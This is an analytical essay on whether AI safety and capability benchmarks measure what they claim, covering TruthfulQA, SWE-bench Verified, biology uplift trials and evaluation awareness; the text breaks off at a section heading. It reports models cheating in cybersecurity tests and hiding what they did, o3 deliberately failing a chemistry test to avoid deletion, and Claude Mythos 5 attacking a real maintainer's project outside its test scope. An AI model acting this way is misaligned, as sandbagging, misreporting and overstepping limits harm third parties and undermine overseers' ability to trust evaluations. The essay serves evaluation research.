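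Lin and colleagues' definition makes a real improvement quite plausible, because a model that avoids false statements has to know which statements are false, or else keep quiet. A doctor who learns more medicine will tell patients fewer falsehoods, and so becomes more truthful in this sense without becoming more honest. Ren and colleagues accept that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates with capability, the property will probably improve in more capable models. In that case they advise safety researchers to work on other problems, which may be good advice even if the benchmark is valid.

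To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one factor while keeping the other fixed. Lin and colleagues had done this on a small scale by giving the same version of GPT-3 different instructions, some encouraging true answers and others false ones. Its truthfulness changed significantly, but the share of answers that were both true and informative did not, so the gain in truthfulness must have come mostly from true answers that said little. The score on written answers therefore depends partly on how readily a model gives a definite answer, as well as on its knowledge. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, so their correlation may not hold for written answers.

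For one kind of benchmark they could show exactly how capability gets into the score. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 70 per cent sure of its answers, it gets 70 per cent of them right. A common measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. In the simplest case, where each answer is either right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose model A is always 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time, while model B is always 85 per cent sure and is right 95 per cent of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. B is underconfident but scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across the chat models, the Brier score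 correlated with accuracy at 0.955, compared with 0.201 for a measure based on the first term alone.

In this case the correlation did point to a fault, but the algebra established it. No such formula divides a TruthfulQA score into knowledge and caution, so how much the correlation matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. It hardly affects the claim that one model repeats fewer common misconceptions than another. But suppose a developer cites a higher score as evidence that a new honesty training method works, and the new model is also larger. The developer then has to rule out size as the explanation, and can do so by training the same model with and without the method.

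### Later tests of the same inference

A model is honest when what it says matches what it believes, which is different from being truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty separately by putting models under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models often lied under pressure even though most of them score highly on truthfulness benchmarks. This is evidence against using TruthfulQA to measure honesty or deception, as researchers commonly do, but not against the narrower claim that Lin and colleagues made.

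Other safety tests show little relation to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models with access to tools tend to act unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general language ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most prone to unsafe behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and much less prone to it. A low correlation isn't evidence that a benchmark is valid, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, because random scores would also tend to have little correlation with capability.

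Correlations from a few models can also be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents, R-Judge and AgentHarm. Across seven models their scores correlated at −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The seven-model result was not strong evidence, because its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.94 to +0.22.

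The capability score may itself partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The first principal component always explained at least 73 per cent of the variance in scores, and in one typical run, model size accounted for about half of the variation in this component (R² = 0.528). Kearns argues that components like this stand in for size, and that the "general ability" other researchers have found is mostly an illusion.

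The results support the first point better than the second. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between sets of puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of it was not due to size. Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size, replaces one dominant factor with three substantial ones. But a version without size finds nearly the same three, provided it allows scores to level off near the top and bottom of the scale. Allowing for this leveling off therefore seems to explain the split better than including size does. Kearns tested no safety benchmarks, but the thesis suggests a more cautious description of the TruthfulQA result, which is that larger models of that generation did better. The correlation of 0.831 with compute fits this description at least as well.

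### Two surveys of benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, took a different approach and examined what designers wrote about their benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found that:

- 21.8 per cent of the papers didn't define what the benchmark was supposed to measure.
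- 47.8 per cent of the definitions in the other papers were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness".
- 46.6 per cent gave no evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard for evidence was lenient. Designers could meet it by suggesting that their benchmark captured users' intentions better than others did. The reviewers also agreed only moderately with each other. When two reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey covers benchmarks of every kind, not just safety, and leaves out those that companies released without peer review.

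*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) cover only predefined risks, for example by testing models with a fixed list of known attacks. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks. Pass or fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 (79 per cent), and 143 (68 per cent) test one prompt and one answer at a time. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

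None of these figures measures what share of safety benchmarks are invalid. A fixed list of known attacks may be an excellent measure of resistance to those attacks, and is misleading only when someone calls the result "safety". Similarly, pass-or-fail scoring measures how often a model fails but not how much harm the failures could do. If one model helps with ten of 200 harmful requests, all for insulting poems, and another helps with five, all for nerve agents, the second gets the better score even though its failures could do far more harm.

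Yu and colleagues trace such problems to chains of proxies. Designers use a set of prompts to stand in for a kind of harm, then a number to stand in for a model's responses. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. TruthfulQA would do well by Bean and colleagues' standards because it has an explicit definition and several validity checks. It would do less well by Yu and colleagues' standards because its questions are fixed and its score is the share of answers that are true. Its designers could provide nearly all the documentation asked of them, and we still might not know whether a higher score reflects anything besides a larger model.

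### Describing an action and taking it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise benchmarks that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, or what would be right. In one benchmark, the model is a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Inferring a model's safety from such answers requires two assumptions. The first is that the answers predict how the model behaves as an agent inside a scaffold, the software that supplies it with information and turns its output into actions. The second is that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in another.

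They mainly dispute the first assumption. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it has the access it needs to copy itself secretly, then asks whether it will do so. An agent in the same position would receive a jumble of lunch plans, office gossip, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's upgrade. Nothing in this would indicate that the agent had a decision to make. The agent would also have many more options than yes or no, and could see the results of one step before taking the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that a model may be unable or disinclined to report accurately what it would do.

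They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirically open. Their argument still shows why a low correlation with capability is not enough to establish that a benchmark measures what it claims. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, one of the benchmarks they criticise, don't rise with general capability in Ren and colleagues' results, but its text adventures may still be a poor guide to what agents do. TruthfulQA largely escapes this objection, since a model that answers a question falsely has said something false. So does HarmBench, since a model that writes a phishing email has done the harmful thing rather than only predicting that it would.

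### Judging one benchmark by the record of others

Wright's no-contrary-evidence condition is met only if there is no sufficient reason to think a benchmark's validity assumption untrue. The record of other safety benchmarks can provide such a reason if it is a record of failures, even when a researcher knows only that the benchmark in question is a safety benchmark. Similarly, if you learn that 60 per cent of the clocks in your hotel are wrong, you have a reason to doubt the one in your room, even if it looks fine.

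The surveys mostly record missing evidence, and a benchmark that nobody has shown to be valid may still be valid. Showing that it is invalid requires evidence that its score doesn't track the property it claims to measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* comes close to showing this for R-Judge, on which always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested received. All five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some degree, which the constant answer cannot do. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), whose survey *EvalSafetyGap* covers 373 studies, similarly say that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid but does weaken conclusions drawn from small differences in score.

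How auditors choose benchmarks affects what we can infer from their results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90 safety benchmarks have no evidence of validity, and auditors have run thorough criterion checks on 20 of them, of which 12 failed. If the auditors chose the 20 at random, the best estimate is that 60 per cent of the 90 are invalid. If they chose benchmarks that already looked suspicious, we know only that 12 are invalid and eight are valid, so the invalid share of the 90 could be anywhere from 13 per cent (12/90) to 91 per cent (82/90). Real audits are more like the second case, because researchers tend to audit benchmarks that are popular or doubtful, so the real failure rate is unknown.

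Suppose, though, that the auditors did choose at random. An unexamined benchmark from the 90 then has a probability of 0.4 of being valid. Its validity assumption is more likely false than true, which is surely a sufficient reason not to trust it. Evidence about the particular benchmark can change this. Say its designers run a control experiment like Lin and colleagues', which a valid benchmark would pass with probability 0.9 and an invalid one with probability 0.2. If it passes,

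Pr(valid | pass) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The benchmark is now also in the group that has some evidence of validity. Suppose a random audit of 20 benchmarks in that group found five failures, which again gives a probability of 0.75 that this one is valid. Raising that figure to 0.93 because of the control experiment would count the experiment twice, since it is what put the benchmark in this group. A researcher should start from the narrowest class with a known failure rate and add only evidence that the class doesn't already reflect. With one in four such benchmarks failing, the researcher still can't treat this one's validity as settled.

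The real surveys don't provide a base rate of failure, so they don't by themselves defeat an entitlement to trust a particular benchmark. But they do remove one common reason for trust, the assumption that somebody must have checked a benchmark before a leading conference published it. They also bear on Wright's regress condition. Just over half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered some evidence of validity, and 31.2 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Much of this evidence may be weak, but designers who offer none will struggle to argue that they had nothing more secure to check their scores against.

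## Coding and biology tests: when a benchmark can be checked against the work itself

Tests of coding and biology are easier to check than most safety benchmarks because people can inspect the work itself. A software project's maintainers can read a change to its code, and laboratory staff can see whether a beginner has finished a task, whereas nobody can directly observe a model's willingness to refuse. These tests bear on safety because AI companies use them to judge how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI, for example, tracks how well its models do software engineering without human help as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

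### How SWE-bench Verified scores a code change

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (a report that something in the software was broken or missing) that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model's code change must pass two sets of automatic tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the change fixes the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else.

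Researchers had good reasons to trust this benchmark. The problems were real, the scoring didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, and OpenAI had already repaired it once. Some tests in the original 2023 version rejected correct solutions, and some problems were too vague to solve, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and kept the best 500.

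The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent, was that the tests required some detail of the original fix, such as a function with a particular name, that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't specify.

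These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model tended to fail, and problems with unfair tests would be among them. But 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems is 82, so at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a setting that the tests required but the issue didn't mention. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Subtracting them wouldn't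 leave a score that measures only skill, because a model may have guessed some of the missing details and may have remembered others on problems that looked fair.

Unfair tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out. If a test requires code to use a name that the problem description doesn't mention, a programmer who solves the problem independently fails and one who remembers the answer passes. The more tests like this a benchmark has, the more its scores depend on having seen the answers before.

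OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In a later audit of coding evaluations, OpenAI found similar faults and traced them to the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular fix.

### What maintainers would accept

OpenAI's audit covered problems that models failed, while METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, looked at code that had passed. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 changes written by five models. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems and three of the 12 projects. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

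METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 50 of 100 problems, and the maintainers accept 17 of them. The raw gap is 33 points. The adjustment raises the 17 to 17/0.68 = 25, which reduces the gap to 25 points. In METR's actual results, about half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. The gap, averaged over the five models, was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7.

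Some of the rejected changes fixed the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The rejections for style count against the claim that models produce code a project can use, but not against the claim that they can fix bugs. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of passing review, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again.

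METR's results appear to conflict with OpenAI's on one point. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had wrongly rejected a change. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as 19 per cent. The two organisations also checked different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct change, while METR's maintainers judged changes that models had written. Those changes may be bad even when the test they failed was unfair.

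An earlier comparison by METR used METR staff as reviewers and tested one model on 18 much larger tasks. The newer study is better evidence about SWE-bench Verified, but the typical human fix in it was only about 17 lines long, so it may be weak evidence about how models handle large changes.

Models with similar benchmark scores may also differ in how useful people find them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have similar top scores on most of the benchmarks that OpenAI published with Astra. But feedback from Astra's users was mostly negative, and thezvi thinks this is because Astra often misjudges what the user wanted, even though it solves very hard problems. Benchmark items usually specify exactly what to do, so they wouldn't reveal this weakness.

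This is one blogger's reading of users' comments, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's blind reviews.

### Passing a test without doing the task

A model may also get the right answer by a method the test was supposed to rule out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system by breaking into it, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat in some of these tests. Some models searched for the answer online, and some attacked systems that weren't part of the test.

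An attempt to cheat may fail, so we can't infer from this how many of the models' successes were false. AISI's counts are also minimums, because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. Asking the models was little help, since they often didn't admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

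AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing a capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. Reading transcripts relies on safer assumptions than trusting that a correct answer was reached without cheating. Anyone who reports such a score without having the transcripts checked has therefore skipped a check that was available to them. AISI warns that the method may work less well on future models, which could find ways of cheating that a reader wouldn't recognise.

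### Biology tests and laboratory trials

Companies once used biology tests mainly to rule out danger, because a model that knew less virology than a virologist seemed unlikely to turn a beginner into one. By early 2025 this reasoning no longer applied. According to an organiser of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers then had to interpret high scores, and many took them as a sign of uplift, the extra ability a person gets from using a model.

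Two trials published in February 2026 measured uplift, or how much language models help beginners with biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered questions and did tasks on a computer. Those with access to models beat those with only the internet on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The nonprofit Active Site ran this trial, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

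| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 57 beginners | 153 beginners |
| **Main outcome** | Accuracy on biology questions and tasks | Finishing all three core laboratory tasks |
| **Result** | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| **95% interval for the ratio** | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Accuracy and completion are different outcomes, so we can't use the two ratios to calculate exactly how much uplift disappears in the laboratory. But the trials used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the contrast isn't simply due to one group having better models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cautiously concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

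The laboratory result is based on very few successes. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without them. Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The uncertainty interval includes the possibility that models cut the success rate to a quarter and the possibility that they more than doubled it.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People who had access to them got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

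Experts had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 47 specialists before the results came out. The forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of participants with models would finish, compared with 12 per cent of those without. The basis for these forecasts wasn't a reliable guide to what happened in the laboratory, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk afterwards.

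### What the gap was due to

A common explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can get from text. Both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues add that experts write test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that much of the trouble had started before the practical work began. One task opened with a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the model group had got this step right, and that 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to finish the task. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate among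 people with a workable plan to 41 per cent (12 of 29). Some of the others might have failed at the practical part anyway, but the models' bad advice had left them no chance.

The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that later trials could find more uplift. The gap between test and trial shows that in mid-2025 a high score on biology questions was poor evidence that a model would help a beginner finish laboratory work. It doesn't show that a lack of practical skill will stop beginners who get better advice, or how much a model released in late 2026 would help them.

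### Why a good check leaves less to take on trust

Wright's regress condition holds only if every attempt to justify an assumption rests on others that are no more secure. One assumption behind SWE-bench Verified is that a project would accept a change that passes the tests. METR's check of this assumption relies on maintainers knowing what their project accepts. They could hardly be wrong about this in general, since a project accepts what its maintainers accept. The check also relies on maintainers judging the models' changes and the human ones by the same standard. METR supported this by not telling them which were which, although they might have recognised some of the old human fixes.

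These assumptions are safer than the one they are used to test, which is that every acceptable fix will pass tests written for one person's fix and every unacceptable one will fail. Researchers therefore aren't entitled to assume that the pass rate is the rate of acceptable changes, but they can check whether it is, as METR has done.

The laboratory trial has a similar advantage. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much more talented than the other, and it is far easier to establish whether somebody has finished a task than what a test score implies about that. The regress condition is therefore not met for the assumption that biology scores track how much a model helps beginners with tasks like these.

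Researchers may still be entitled to assume part of a broader claim. The attackers who worry governments would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and work in secret, and nobody can recruit them for a randomised trial. The trial left out those stages, so anyone who uses it to estimate the danger from real attackers has to assume that its participants resemble them in the relevant ways. That assumption isn't obviously safer than the ones behind a biology test. But the lack of a more direct check doesn't entitle researchers to rely on it, because trusting a falsely reassuring score could leave everyone much worse off than having no score.

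### How weak can a check be?

The maintainers' verdicts on individual changes weren't very consistent, since they turned down about a third of the fixes their projects had once accepted. A verdict on any single change may therefore be no more reliable than the tests, but this inconsistency doesn't explain the average gap.

In the example above, the tests passed 50 changes and the maintainers accepted 17 of them. Let q be the share of the 50 that are really acceptable, s the chance that a maintainer accepts an acceptable change, and f the chance that they accept an unacceptable one. Then

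17/50 = sq + f(1 − q)

METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones (s = 0.68, f = 0), which makes q equal to 0.5, or 25 changes. If maintainers also accept a tenth of the bad changes, q falls to about 0.41, or 21 changes, so allowing for this kind of error makes the benchmark look worse. If instead they recognised some of the human fixes and judged them more leniently, s for an unfamiliar change might be only 0.55. With f = 0 again, q would then rise to 0.62, or 31 changes. For all 50 to be acceptable, the maintainers would have to reject two-thirds of good changes, about twice the rate at which they rejected the human ones. That seems unlikely, so inconsistent judges can still give a reliable answer about an average.

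Small samples are harder to excuse. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of people to finish without models and 40 per cent with them. With the much lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose that you began by thinking it equally likely that models have no effect and that they double the odds. If there is no effect, a trial like this finds nothing significant about 95 per cent of the time. After learning only that it found nothing significant, you should think

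Pr(doubling | nothing significant) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

This is down from 0.5, so the result barely helps distinguish these two possibilities. The same calculation for a tripling gives 0.22. The full counts are a little stronger as evidence against a large effect, because slightly fewer people finished with models than without.

This was the largest trial of its kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. Studies that small can miss a real effect, so failing to detect one doesn't show that it is absent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans without doing any laboratory work. It mentions the small sample and an outlier, but concludes that neither of the two models it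 compared materially helps novices. The data could show, at most, that the trial found no clear difference.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The organiser writing for METR puts Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. The trial also took a team of four more than a year. A graduate student couldn't have run it, but others can learn from it without repeating it, and a public check changes what everyone who knows of it is entitled to assume.

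Delay is more serious, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release. Four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. The organiser proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to interpret the benchmarks that companies run in between. This resembles correcting a mercury thermometer with an air thermometer. But the method needs a stable relation between score and uplift, and one trial measures that relation at only one point. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds worrying uplift, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

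Another way to reduce the gap is to make the test more like the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark that gives models raw experimental data from 100 routine tasks, because the tidy figures in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity that scientists deal with. A good score would be better evidence of useful laboratory knowledge, but the test still doesn't involve a beginner.

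### Whether trust in a score expires

METR's 24-point gap applies to models released up to September 2025, and Active Site's trial applies to those of mid-2025. Someone who relies on either in December 2026 is applying an old check to a new kind of model. Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* that every score should have an expiry date. They suggest that a rating by crowd workers might be good for weeks, a controlled study for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. After that date, they would lower the score's reliability to a floor meaning "uncertain, not disproved" until someone repeats the evaluation.

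On Wright's account, nobody loses an entitlement just because time passes. They lose it when there is a sufficient reason for doubt. We can reconcile the two views if such reasons tend to build up without anyone noticing. A developer may not know that its latest training data contains the test, so the users of a benchmark can't wait for an announcement. Suppose that a benchmark has a probability of 0.9 of being valid for the models of the day, and that each month there is a 5 per cent chance that something unnoticed spoils it. After t months,

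Pr(still valid) = 0.9 × 0.95ᵗ

This gives a probability of 0.66 that the benchmark still works after six months and 0.49 after a year. By then it is slightly more likely than not to have failed, so its age alone is a reason to doubt it. But the monthly figure is invented, and Gilda and Gilda haven't tested their own time windows either. They leave the rate of decay to future research and say only that memorised answers tend to make fixed tests useless within six to twelve months. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, so a one-year limit would have prompted a new check six months earlier.

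They anticipate the objection that people might rerun a test only to renew its date, and reply that a new result from a weak method is still weak. This doesn't quite deal with memorised answers, because a model that has memorised the test will pass it again. To renew trust in the benchmark, someone has to write new problems or compare the scores with real work again.

A single expiry date for a paper also ignores that its claims go out of date at different rates. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a dated result is still evidence about the system tested, and recommends updating individual claims rather than discarding whole papers. The maintainers' verdicts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code are as good now as when they were given, but applying the same 24-point correction to Claude Fable 5.2 has become doubtful.

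Scores can remain useful for ranking models after they stop being useful for other purposes. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, chose its questions in August 2026 so that the models of the time would score between 46.9 and 74.6 per cent. Seven weeks later, only 29 of 108 models were in that range and the best scored 91.6 per cent. The benchmark was now easier than intended for the best models, but scores still spread over 91 points, so it could tell most models apart.

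An expiry date is therefore most useful when it applies to a particular claim and comes with conditions that would end the claim sooner. For a biology test, the claim might be that models scoring below a certain level don't help beginners finish laboratory work. It could expire after six months, or sooner if a developer releases a model that makes fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the last trial.

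## Claude Mythos 5 and its successors: when a model may know it is being tested

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* separates capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down. Using propensity evaluations, often called alignment tests, means assuming that a model's behavior in the test predicts its behavior in use. A model that behaves well during a test may behave differently elsewhere, whereas code it writes during the test runs the same way afterwards.

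Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Safety benchmarks may not measure what they claim if models behave differently when they recognise a test, as drivers do when they slow down for a speed camera they know about. Evaluation awareness can affect capability tests too. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, hid a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

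### The July 2026 incident

Claude Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model that only selected organisations may use. In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well Mythos 5 and six other models could break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

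Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The other six models did so in one of their 79 combined runs. The 95 per cent interval for Mythos 5's rate is wide, from about 11 to 35 per cent, but the difference from the other models is hard to attribute to chance.

### What the two investigations found

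AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because the evidence suggested that the maintainer was part of the exercise. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

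After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even after 16 edits. Also adding a section that told the model not to attack clearly had a large effect, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs, when ideally it would have attacked in none.

These results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that a model's answer about an action is a poor guide to whether it will take that action. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

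The researchers then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario set a cybersecurity task with a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
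|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but seemingly for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry out an attack, its score partly measures ability, and a more capable model with the same tendencies would do worse. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to later OpenAI models.

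The rate of 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, looks like a great improvement. But Mythos 5.1 was one of the five other models that frequently attacked in the replays of the July incident. A replay starts when an attack is already under way, whereas in the 100 scenarios the model has to begin one. Mythos 5.1 may therefore be much better at not starting an attack than at stopping one. The improvement was also smaller in Anthropic's own simulations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Mythos 5.1's runs, down from roughly 80 per cent. The rate fell by a factor of less than three in Anthropic's test and about 200 in AISI's, so a buyer's idea of how much the model had changed would depend heavily on which test they had seen.

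The two organisations agree about Mythos 5 itself. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the GitHub attack from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. They agree less about why later models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. AISI's stated position, given by Järviniemi and colleagues, is that the newer Anthropic models recognised the test much more often, so it can't confidently credit better alignment for the fall. This stops short of naming awareness as the cause. Both causes may have contributed, and the rates in the table can't separate them.

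### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

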